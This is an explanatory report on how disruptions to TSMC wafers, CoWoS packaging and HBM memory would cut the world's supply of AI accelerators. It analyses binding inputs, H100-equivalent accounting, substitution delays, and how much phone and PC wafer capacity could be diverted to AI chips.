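# How chip supply shocks would affect the world's supply of AI compute

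## What a chip supply shock is and how AI compute is counted

AI compute is the computing power available to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nearly all of it comes from accelerators, which are chip packages built for the arithmetic inside neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A chip supply shock is a sudden loss of some or all of the factory output that goes into new accelerators. An earthquake, fire, blockade, war or government order could cause one. The subject gets attention because so few factories make the parts. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the large majority of the world's most advanced processor chips, most of them in Taiwan, and also controls the packaging step that turns those chips into accelerators. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make the memory.

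### From wafer to data centre

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. In a chip factory, or fab, machines print and etch circuits onto the wafer layer by layer until it carries dozens of processor dies. Manufacturing generations are named in nanometres, and "leading-edge" here means 5 nanometres and below. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many of these wafers go into AI chips. According to its *Methodology*, the leading accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use dies from TSMC's 5-nanometre or 3-nanometre families (N5 and N3), and TSMC has roughly 90% of world capacity at that level. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) also lists Samsung among its wafer suppliers. For now the N3 wafers come from Taiwan. TSMC's second Arizona fab should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to the report on the company's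 October 2026 earnings call in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, put the time to process a wafer at about three months for N5 and much longer for N3, but the article predates N3's volume production. *From Latency to Reaction*, an analysis by the industry's trade association, SEMI, found that the average time a wafer spends in a fab has grown 14.8% a year since 2020, a rate that doubles it in five years. Neither source gives a current figure for N3. Four months is plausible, but it is only a guess.

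Technicians then test the wafer and cut it into dies, which takes one to four weeks by Epoch AI's estimate. Typically 50–85% of the dies on an advanced wafer work.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made in parallel with the processor, in other companies' factories. It consists of memory chips stacked so that the processor can read them very quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make it, as does Micron, an American company with large memory fabs in Taiwan and Japan. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) expected SK Hynix to keep the dominant share of supply in 2026. The newest generation, HBM4, sits on a specialised logic die, and memory makers have turned to foundries (firms that make chips to other companies' designs) for that die, as TrendForce (2025) explained. A foundry outage could therefore hold up memory as well as processors.

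Advanced packaging joins processor dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the dies and HBM sit side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon that contains wiring but no transistors. The assembly then goes onto a substrate that connects it to a circuit board, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion*. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. Packaging can't begin until the HBM is available, and if a package fails, its dies and memory are scrapped.

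Finished accelerators go to contract manufacturers, who build them into servers. Nvidia names Hon Hai and Wistron, which are Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, whose main factories are in Thailand. It says its supply chain is mainly in Asia and is expanding in the United States and Latin America. Installation comes last, and how long it takes depends on whether a building with power and cooling is ready.

Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its wafer is finished (range: eight to fourteen). An N5 chip also spends three months in the fab, so it takes 23 weeks from the start of fabrication to sale. An N3 chip takes about 27 weeks, using the guess of four months in the fab. The table shows what would happen if one step stopped while all the others continued. Its last column is inferred from Epoch AI's lags and doesn't account for anything in storage.

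| Step | Who and where | Time | If only this step stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC, mainly Taiwan | About 3 months (N5), longer (N3) | Finished wafers keep moving; sales last about ten weeks |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, with fabs in Taiwan and Japan | Parallel to the wafers | No new packages start; sales last about eight weeks |
| Wafer test and dicing | TSMC and outside test firms | 1–4 weeks | Packages already started keep moving; sales last about eight weeks |
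| CoWoS, final assembly and test | TSMC, mainly Taiwan; some outside packaging firms | About 8 weeks | Only packages already past CoWoS reach buyers |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai, Wistron, Fabrinet and others | Varies | Accelerators pile up unused |

A disaster in Taiwan could stop several of the steps in these rows at once and trap half-finished goods partway through production. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia had $8.8 billion of unfinished products on its books, along with $8.8 billion of finished products and $3.8 billion of raw materials, all valued at cost.

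### The H100-equivalent

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a plain count of chips means little. The usual remedy is to convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of deliveries by the largest designers, applies this rule:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

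Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI bases the comparison on 8-bit arithmetic because the major laboratories now use it widely, and says that another number format would make little difference to the ratios in most cases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported an early total from the same database of more than 15 million H100e worldwide, and the total is now higher.

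Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications. Of the things it omits, memory matters most for supply shocks. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak processing speed as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100e, but it has 141 gigabytes of HBM to the H100's 80. The H200 is clearly better for running large models, which have to fit in memory and be read into the processor repeatedly. If an HBM shortage led designers to ship accelerators with less memory, the world's total compute in H100e would stay the same but be less useful.

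The unit also doesn't measure networking. A hundred thousand accelerators with fast links in one building can train a single large model together much more easily than the same number spread over fifty sites, but both count as the same H100e. The unit doesn't measure energy efficiency either. Older chips generally need more electricity per operation, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it. Both facts would matter more after a shock, when owners would want to keep old hardware running.

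The database counts chips delivered, whether or not they have been installed, and does not subtract retired chips. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The estimates are precise enough to distinguish a halving of supply from a 10% dip, but are poorly suited to judging differences of a few percent.

### Stock and flow

The installed stock is all the accelerators in working order at a given moment, and the flow is the new accelerators that arrive each quarter. Losing a factory reduces the flow, either at once or when the goods already in the pipeline run out, but it doesn't reduce the stock. Similarly, if every car factory closed tomorrow, there would be just as many cars on the road next week.

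Suppose the world has 1,000 H100e installed, 200 more arrive every quarter, and none wear out. After a year it has 1,800. If every accelerator factory stops on the first day and the pipeline is empty, the world still has 1,000 after a year, which is 56% of what it would have had. That percentage is the gap to trend. If one quarter's deliveries had already passed the damaged production step, the stock reaches 1,200, or 67% of trend. If the shock only halves production and the pipeline is again empty, the stock reaches 1,400, or 78%.

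In practice, accelerators fail and owners retire them. At a hypothetical attrition rate of 5% a year, the original 1,000 would shrink to 950. The flow of new chips has also been growing fast. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's stock would be less than two years old even if no chip ever wore out. With a growing flow, compute would fall behind its trend much more quickly after a cutoff than in the example, where the flow is a steady 200 a quarter. A cutoff would therefore look much worse measured against the trend than measured by total compute, which would hold up well for as long as the hardware lasted.

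### Kinds of shock

A partial loss removes some share of one input while the rest of the chain keeps working, as when an earthquake closes one packaging plant for a month. Its effect depends on whether a shortage of that input was already limiting how many accelerators could be finished. A cutoff stops all or almost all production of new accelerators. Destroying TSMC's Taiwanese fabs would come close to a cutoff.

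The effect of a shock also depends on whether the world loses capacity, because fabs, tools or the people who run them are gone or idle, or loses transport, so that the factories still stand but nothing gets in or out. A loss of transport can end in a day if ships and aircraft start moving again, and goods finished in the meantime can then be collected. If it lasts long, it becomes a loss of capacity, because fabs need a steady supply of materials, spare parts and power.

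Transport disruptions can also disable factories far from the disruption itself. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a newsletter item and a thin source, raised the question of how much of Arizona's wafer output still has to travel to Taiwan for packaging. Any wafer that does is as exposed to a blockade as one made in Taiwan. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, including packaging fabs meant to end this dependence on Taiwan, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the schedule would depend on the market.

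Lost capacity takes years to replace, but the number of years is less certain than the commonly quoted figures suggest. Wei said on the same call that a new technology now takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production, but that includes inventing the process, which nobody would have to do again for N3. The additional N3 fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, is a better guide. TSMC announced it in October 2026 and plans to start production there in the first half of 2028, about 15 to 20 months later. But TSMC is building that fab in peacetime and close to its own engineers, advantages that anyone rebuilding after the loss of Taiwan would lack. It may also have begun preparing before the announcement.

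Export controls belong in a different category. When the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, it stranded an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 chips that had already been made, according to Epoch AI. The restriction changed who could get accelerators but didn't reduce the world's capacity to produce them.

### The chain of effects and the evidence for each link

A chip supply shock passes through several stages. Manufacturers lose an input and make fewer accelerators, the stock of accelerators falls behind its trend, prices change, developers change what they train, and some owners end up with a larger share of the stock. No single study covers all of these stages, and the quality of the evidence varies greatly by stage.

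Component accounts estimate how much of each input the big chip designers use, and so which input would run out first. Wafer allocation data show how much leading-edge capacity goes to phones and PCs and might be diverted to AI. Operators of large clusters have published records of how often their accelerators fail and when they replace them. Stock and flow calculations combine such rates with deliveries to estimate how long existing compute could make up for a cutoff of new chips. A few fabs have lost access to tool servicing and spare parts, and their histories give some idea of how long production can continue without outside help. Scenario studies of Taiwan examine a quarantine, a blockade or the destruction of the fabs.

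The evidence for the later stages is more indirect. Accelerator prices and cloud rental rates from real shortages indicate how buyers would respond. Training experiments test whether developers can combine existing accelerators, some of them old or far apart, for larger runs. Forecasting models estimate how much a given loss of compute would delay frontier AI, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Ownership estimates indicate who would hold the remaining compute.

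### A market without slack

Competitors can make up part of a loss if they have idle production lines, but the accelerator industry had very few in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that the three main inputs (leading-edge wafers, CoWoS and HBM) have been scarce relative to demand since 2023, and the 2026 boom made the shortage worse. Wei said in June that supply "restrictions are everywhere", and the shortage extended to the machines TSMC needs to expand (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The wait for packaging equipment had reached eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Outside packaging firms were adding lines in July, but Wei said on that month's earnings call that CoWoS capacity remained "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

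On its October call, TSMC said that demand still exceeded supply and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. Wei said on the same call that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. As a supplier, TSMC has reasons to talk up demand for its own product, but it was backing the claim with $60–64 billion of capital spending in 2026.

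So if a factory were lost in these conditions, no comparable factory would have spare capacity to take over its orders. Accelerator makers could replace the missing wafers only by outbidding other customers for the lines still running. Apple is the largest of those customers, and together with Nvidia it dominates TSMC's advanced capacity, according to supply chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

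## Component accounts: which input limits accelerator output

In a market this tight every input is scarce, but one usually runs out first. This binding input limits how many accelerators manufacturers can finish. The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which estimates how much of the world's leading-edge wafers, CoWoS capacity and HBM goes into accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that chip counts alone can't identify the binding input, because two accelerators may need very different amounts of memory and packaging. The dataset covers 2024 and 2025. For 2026 there are only analysts' models, trade press reports and suppliers' remarks.

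### How Epoch AI builds the estimates

Epoch AI starts with the number of accelerators of each type sold in a quarter, which it infers largely from company revenue. It then works back to the inputs that the factories must have used:

- Processor wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- CoWoS wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM in dollars = accelerators × gigabytes each × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

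The number of accelerators per wafer depends on die size, the number of dies in each package, and yield, which is the share of dies that work. Packaging is also done on 300-millimetre wafers, so the industry states CoWoS capacity in wafers per month.

A million accelerators with two large dies each would use about 49,000 processor wafers and 69,000 CoWoS wafers. This assumes, for illustration, that a processor wafer holds enough dies for 30 accelerators and 70% of the dies work, while a CoWoS wafer holds 15 packages and 97% of them work. With 192 gigabytes each, the accelerators would also use almost 200 million gigabytes of HBM.

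Epoch AI uses a different method to estimate the supply of each input. For processor wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing generation by an estimated price, about $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, and scales the result up to include other foundries. For CoWoS, it interpolates linearly between analysts' estimates of year-end capacity. It measures HBM in dollars, based on a world market of about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

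Unsold accelerators have also used up inputs, so Epoch AI converts the inventories on Nvidia's and AMD's balance sheets into chips. It has to guess how far along the unfinished chips were. In its central case, it assumes 70% of Nvidia's unfinished chips had already entered packaging.

Epoch AI measures the uncertainty by running the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. It trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones. The HBM figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is especially uncertain because the model assigns a large part of Nvidia's year-end inventory to that quarter.

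Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's counts of 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 are 4–13% above SemiAnalysis's, and its figure for Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 is within 3% of JP Morgan's. The gap is wider for Google's CoWoS use in 2025, which JP Morgan estimates at 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI at 81,000, though JP Morgan's number may include other customers of Broadcom, Google's chip partner. These checks are not fully independent, because SemiWiki and TrendForce supplied some of the outside estimates and also some of the capacity figures in the model.

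### What the four designers used

By this method, the four designers used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of HBM in 2025, but only about 10% of leading-edge wafers. Nvidia alone used 59% of the CoWoS capacity and 69% of the HBM.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put the shares of CoWoS and HBM above 90% and the share of wafers at about 12%. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives 80–85% for CoWoS and about 11% for wafers.

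The lowest CoWoS figure is low because it covers the months after the packaging shortage eased. The 87% is an average for the whole year, including a first quarter at 99%.

The figure above 90% is probably higher than the 87% because it divides by a smaller packaging capacity. It compares accelerators sold in 2025 with capacity eight weeks earlier, when TSMC had fewer lines, which gives a denominator of 580,000–625,000 wafers. The 87% uses capacity in the calendar year, about 645,000 wafers. If the designers used 560,000 wafers, the smaller denominator gives 90–97%, enough to explain the gap by itself. But the two calculations also treat unfinished chips differently, so the match may be partly coincidence.

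Buying a high share of an input's supply doesn't prove that the input limits accelerator output. Factories make CoWoS packages and HBM almost entirely for AI, so AI designers would take most of both even in a glut. The supply that Epoch AI can't attribute to the four designers might be other companies' demand, idle capacity or error. Shares are more informative when they change while suppliers report being sold out.

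### How the binding input moved

Packaging was the first input to limit accelerator output. The four designers took 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 at the end of 2025, and the designers' share fell to 83–86%. Supply varied by type of CoWoS. In mid-2025, unused stock of the older CoWoS-S built up while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips need, remained scarce.

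TSMC's CoWoS capacity was so well known as the bottleneck that *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) used it to estimate AI hardware output. This was a reasonable shortcut in early 2025, but by the end of the year HBM supply would have given a better estimate.

The four designers' share of HBM was 64–68% for most of 2024, then reached 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. It rose because newer accelerators carry much more memory (Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80) and because American export controls, which took effect in December 2024, cut off most Chinese buyers. Those buyers had anticipated the controls, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China that December.

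In 2026, wafers joined memory as a limit on accelerator output. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were moving their main accelerators to TSMC's N3 family, which AMD had already adopted. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. It also expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

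This figure differs from the 10% share in Epoch AI's account because the two cover different chips and wafers. Epoch AI counts accelerator dies as a share of all N3 and N5 wafers, while Chiam and colleagues count only N3 wafers and include the processors and networking chips that surround the accelerators. A chip designed for N3 can't be made on a spare N5 wafer, so the N3 share matters more for the newest chips than the combined share.

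Meanwhile, the packaging shortage eased, though it is unclear by how much. TrendForce figures quoted in techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* put CoWoS capacity at 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with the shortfall against demand narrowing from about 20% to 10%. Epoch AI's sources expected only 90,000–110,000 wafers a month. In September, Chen said that 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS were all still in short supply.

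These reports can all be true. If the HBM shortfall is larger than the packaging shortfall, customers can want more packaging than they can get while some packaging lines still lack memory. TSMC also has little reason to build CoWoS lines for wafers it can't make, and Chiam and colleagues say it plans packaging with the N3 limit in mind. HBM and N3 wafers therefore look like the binding inputs for most of 2026, with CoWoS nearly as tight.

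By December, Broadcom had also named optical components and printed circuit boards as limits, according to *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* in EconoTimes, a minor outlet. Boards and optics go into the systems around the accelerator, and Epoch AI's dataset leaves out those systems almost entirely. A shortage of either can leave finished accelerators idle without showing up in any of the three shares.

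Chipmaking tools limit how fast capacity can grow. On the July earnings call, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans because it prepares with its tool suppliers well in advance. But *Remember his face* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in December Wei told a room of customers "we have no extra wafers" and, partly as a joke, blamed the heads of the toolmakers ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials, who were present. After a shock, anyone rebuilding a fab would have to wait for the same machines.

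### Output as a minimum

If every accelerator follows a fixed recipe, output is the smallest of several ratios:

accelerators = minimum of (HBM supply ÷ HBM per accelerator; CoWoS wafers ÷ CoWoS wafers per accelerator; processor wafers ÷ processor wafers per accelerator)

A fuller version would add terms for substrates, boards and every other input. Economists call this a Leontief production function. A kitchen with bread for ten sandwiches and cheese for six can make six, even if it loses enough bread for three.

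To apply the formula to a shock, let *u* be the share of an input's supply that current accelerator output uses and *L* the share of that supply that the shock removes. The remaining supply can support (1 − *L*) ÷ *u* times current output. If this ratio is above 1, the loss doesn't reduce output.

In late 2026, *u* for HBM is close to 1 because the memory makers have sold out. Nobody has published a late-2026 figure for CoWoS. The latest available is Epoch AI's 84% for the end of 2025, which overstates the slack because other AI designers surely used part of the remaining 16%. The table therefore shows output in two cases, one using the 84% figure and one with no slack. It sets current output at 100 and assumes that inputs the shock doesn't affect remain sufficient.

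| Loss | Output if 84% of CoWoS is in use | Output if all CoWoS is in use |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of HBM | 70 | 70 |
| 15% of CoWoS | 100 | 85 |
| 30% of CoWoS | 83 | 70 |
| 30% of HBM and 30% of CoWoS | 70 | 70 |
| 30% of HBM and 50% of CoWoS | 60 | 50 |

Losing 30% of HBM cuts output by 30% in either case. Estimates from Chiam and colleagues imply demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026, or 4.4 billion gigabytes. That is enough for about 15 million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, so losing 30% for a year would remove the memory for about 4.6 million of them. In March, SK Hynix and Samsung were ahead of Micron in reaching the speeds that Nvidia wants from HBM4, so an outage at either Korean company could reduce output of Nvidia's newest chips more than the average suggests.

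The effect of losing 30% of packaging capacity is harder to estimate. On TrendForce's figures, the loss would be 36,000–42,000 wafers a month, roughly TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024. Accelerator output would fall by between 17% and 30%, depending on how much packaging capacity was already idle for lack of memory or wafers. As much as 16% of capacity might have been idle, and losing that part would not reduce output.

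If the supplies of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging both fall by 30%, accelerator output falls by 30%, not 60%, because the memory shortage would already have idled the packaging lines that the second loss removes. For the same reason, repairing the packaging plants would not raise output until more memory arrived. Losses to the same input do compound. If one disaster removes 30% of HBM supply and another removes half of what remains, 35% is left.

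An input's share of spending is a poor guide to how much a shortage of it would reduce accelerator output. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of spending on accelerator components at the end of 2025 and packaging 15%. But if neither had spare supply, losing a third of the packaging would reduce output as much as losing a third of the memory.

### Changing the recipe

In a long shortage, designers would change how much of each component an accelerator uses. The quickest saving would come from using less memory. An accelerator with 192 gigabytes of HBM, the amount in Nvidia's B200, uses a third less than one with 288 gigabytes. If manufacturers switched from the larger amount to the smaller after a 30% loss of HBM, they could make as many accelerators as before, with a little memory left over.

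The H100e total leaves out memory, so it would not reflect this drawback. A model that fills the memory of eight 288-gigabyte accelerators would need twelve of the smaller ones. Companies that serve very large models would therefore gain little from the change, while work limited by arithmetic would suffer less. The industry is currently moving toward more memory per accelerator. Chiam and colleagues expect Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to carry about four times as much HBM as Rubin, so postponing it would save a lot of memory.

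Memory makers could also switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit, and HBM4 nearly four times as much. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free 27,690 million gigabits of ordinary DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. If used for HBM, the same wafers would meet only about 20–27% of that demand, too little to cover a 30% loss. Replacing the full 30% would take 8–11% of the world's DRAM, plus enough equipment to stack the chips.

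Memory makers may also be reluctant to shift wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. By March, profit margins on ordinary memory had matched or even passed those on HBM, so buyers would have to pay more for HBM to attract the wafers. Ordinary memory was also scarce. In September, *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) linked demand for HBM to memory shortages across industries.

Some chips don't use HBM. Groq, for example, built its inference chips around memory on the processor die, which is very fast but so small that a large model takes hundreds of chips. Other designs use graphics memory or ordinary DRAM, which are slower than HBM. These chips can replace HBM-based chips for running some models, especially smaller ones, but they are weak substitutes in training. Those that use graphics memory or ordinary DRAM also don't help if the shock hits the DRAM fabs.

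Packaging has more alternatives. TSMC has already sent CoWoS work to the American firm Amkor and to ASE, the Taiwanese owner of the packaging firm SPIL. Nvidia used Amkor to package H200s for China. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that Amkor and SPIL were expanding capacity for its current and next generations. Intel has a rival technology, EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a full interposer. Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU programmes have adopted it to different degrees.

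An inexperienced packager can make a memory shortage worse by wasting HBM in failed packages. Suppose 85% of a new line's packages work, compared with 97% of TSMC's. Each working accelerator then uses 14% more HBM, and if HBM is binding, the line's output falls by about 12%. Outside packagers also need substrates. Under the same Nvidia announcement, the Taiwanese firm Kinsus plans to expand its substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Production starts in the second half of 2027, and the full addition is due in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the agreement.

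Changing foundries is the slowest switch. Samsung and Intel can make advanced chips, but a design made for TSMC's N3 process doesn't work on theirs, so engineers have to redo much of the physical layout and test the result. The exception is a chip whose owner has already prepared it for two foundries, as Tesla has done with its AI5 and AI6 chips at TSMC and Samsung. Samsung has also entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, though that doesn't mean it could take over production of a whole accelerator.

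If only N3 were lost, a designer could also keep making an older accelerator on N5, which needs no new design. But TSMC has been converting N5 tools to N3, which eases the N3 shortage but leaves less N5 capacity to fall back on. Adding N3 capacity takes a while even for TSMC. Its second Arizona fab was due to receive tools in the fourth quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*), so the final stage before volume production takes most of a year by itself.

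Companies rarely publish how long it takes to switch suppliers, so the estimates below are rough and inferred from production times and announced expansions. They assume that the alternative supplier's factories are undamaged.

| Switch | Likely delay before volume output | What could lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an existing design with less HBM | 2–4 months | Wrong type of memory stack in production |
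| Turn DRAM wafers over to HBM | 6–12 months | Too little stacking equipment |
| Expand an existing chip that uses no HBM | 6–12 months | Scarce processor wafers; software |
| Move packaging to a qualified line at Amkor or ASE | 3–6 months | No spare lines; new ones take 1–2 years |
| Redesign a package for Intel's EMIB | 1–2 years | Substrate shortages |
| Move a processor to Samsung or Intel | 2–3 years | Low yield; lack of capacity |

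By July 2026, shortages at TSMC had pushed orders towards other foundries, packagers and overseas fabs, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*. Those orders give the substitutes practice and a reason to expand before a shock, but they also use up capacity that would otherwise be free when one arrives.

### Normal accounts and crisis behaviour

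The component accounts describe a market in which suppliers honour contracts and factories keep running. In a crisis, buyers may hoard, as Chinese companies did with HBM before the 2024 controls. If one memory maker had an outage, every customer could order more from the other two, leaving some accelerators unfinished while memory sat in a rival's warehouse. Governments could also seize stocks or favour their own companies. The minimum formula leaves out these effects because it assumes that scarce parts go where the matching parts are.

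The dataset also leaves out parts that could limit accelerator output after a shock. A cheap connector or chemical can be in ample supply for years, then become the limiting input when its only large factory burns down. Epoch AI had no reason to track such parts, and past shares of wafers, packaging and memory can't be used to predict a shortage of one.

Quarterly totals are also of little use for working out the order in which stocks would run out. Epoch AI assumes that HBM makes up about half of the GPU-related raw materials on Nvidia's balance sheet. That implies Nvidia held roughly $1.4 billion of HBM in January 2026, enough for about two weeks (plausibly one to three) at its late-2025 rate of use. Memory makers and the partners that build Google's and Amazon's chips may hold more, but Epoch AI's model includes neither.

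## Wafer allocation data: can AI chips take capacity from phones and PCs?

If a shock destroyed some of TSMC's N3 lines, accelerator makers could maintain their output by taking over surviving lines that make phone and PC processors. This works only while phones and PCs still use a substantial share of N3 wafers, and that share was falling fast in 2026.

### How N3 is divided

N3 began as a process for consumer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than the four big accelerator designers combined. Chiam and colleagues put AI's share of N3 at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027, with most of the rest going to phone and PC processors.

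TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, that AI would take 36% of 3-nanometre capacity in 2026, up from 5% in 2025. The article adds that the share could be higher, and doesn't define "AI". If TrendForce counted only accelerators, that would explain part of the gap, because Chiam and colleagues count more than accelerators. The article also reports that Nvidia had moved some wafer starts back to its older Blackwell chips, which don't use N3.

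TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reports that TSMC had raised N3 capacity to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026. 정's *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산* (2026) reports that the company planned to reach 180,000 by the end of the year and 210,000 by mid-2027. That implies roughly 1.8–1.9 million N3 wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues count 437,000 phone wafers for the year, so phones would have nearly a quarter of N3, and PCs and everything else about a sixth.

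Under the 86% forecast, non-AI customers would together get about 350,000 wafers in 2027, down from about 750,000 in 2026, even though total output grows. Some of these customers would leave by choice, since phone makers were already planning to move their newest chips to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2.

The 86% figure should have a wide margin of error. In January, *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), also published by SemiAnalysis, forecast that Nvidia would overtake Apple on N3 by the fourth quarter of 2027. But if AI took 86% of N3 that year, Apple could have at most 14%, and Nvidia would almost certainly have overtaken it much earlier. SemiAnalysis's forecast for N3 seems to have changed a lot in two months.

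### What a phone wafer is worth in accelerators

Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 5% of the 437,000 wafers used for phones to AI chips would let TSMC make about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's TPUv7. Moving 25%, which they call a more extreme scenario, would allow about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs.

The 25% case involves about 109,000 wafers, which works out at only six or seven Rubin GPUs per wafer, fewer than the chip's size suggests. Each Rubin has two main dies, each close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, enough for 30 GPUs if all of them worked. At the 50–85% yields that Epoch AI considers typical, a wafer would supply 15 to 25.

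Other chips in the system explain part of the difference. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes a rack with 72 Rubins, 36 Vera processors, each with a main die as large as a Rubin die, and 36 switch chips. All of these use N3. If the switch die is equally large, each GPU needs the equivalent of three large dies, and a wafer supports 10 to 17 GPUs. Counting Rubin's smaller input and output dies would lower that number slightly.

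A figure of six would mean that only about a third of the dies work. Chiam and colleagues give no yield or die count, so it is unclear why their estimate is this low. They may have assumed poor early yields, or counted only the GPUs that could be finished within the year. If their figure is too low, 25% of the phone wafers could be enough for well over a million Rubins.

Even 0.7 million Rubins would provide around 6 million H100e of compute, compared with about 3.5 million for the 1.5 million TPUs. This assumes, as Chu and colleagues estimate, that Rubin's 8-bit speed is about 3.5 times that of the Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system, which is worth about 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI's early total for all the accelerators in its sales database was just over 15 million H100e.

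### The displacement rule

Suppose N3 produces 100 wafers, of which AI buyers use 60 and phones and PCs use 40. If a shock destroys 30 wafers and AI buyers are served first, they still get their 60, while phones and PCs fall from 40 to 10. If the shock destroys 60 wafers, AI buyers get all of the remaining 40, or 67% of their original supply, and phones and PCs get none.

More generally, let *s* be AI's share of the process before the shock and *L* the share of output that the shock removes. Then, as a fraction of its old level:

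AI output = minimum of (1; (1 − *L*) ÷ *s*)

This has the same form as the calculation for idle packaging lines in the component accounts, except that other customers are using the spare capacity and would have to give it up. AI output falls only when *L* is greater than 1 − *s*.

| AI's share before the shock | AI output after a 30% loss | AI output after a 60% loss | Largest loss AI could absorb |
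|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (all 3–5 nm wafers, 2025; Epoch AI) | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 36% (N3, 2026; TrendForce) | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| 60% (N3, 2026; Chiam and colleagues) | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| 86% (N3, 2027; Chiam and colleagues) | 81% | 47% | 14% |

As AI's share of N3 capacity grows, there is less phone and PC capacity to divert to AI chips in a shortage. With AI's share at 60%, N3 could lose two-fifths of its total capacity without reducing AI chip output, but at 86%, losing a seventh would be enough to reduce it.

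The 12% row includes N5 wafers, while the other rows cover only N3, so it isn't an earlier point on the same trend. TrendForce's figures, which rise from 5% to 36%, are a fairer comparison over time. They also show that the capacity AI chips could still take from phones and PCs is shrinking quickly.

If Nvidia fell back to older designs on N5, it could also try to displace other customers there and build more Blackwells. By Epoch AI's wafer counts, the four designers would have used about 16% of N5 output in 2025 even if they had made none of their dies on N3.

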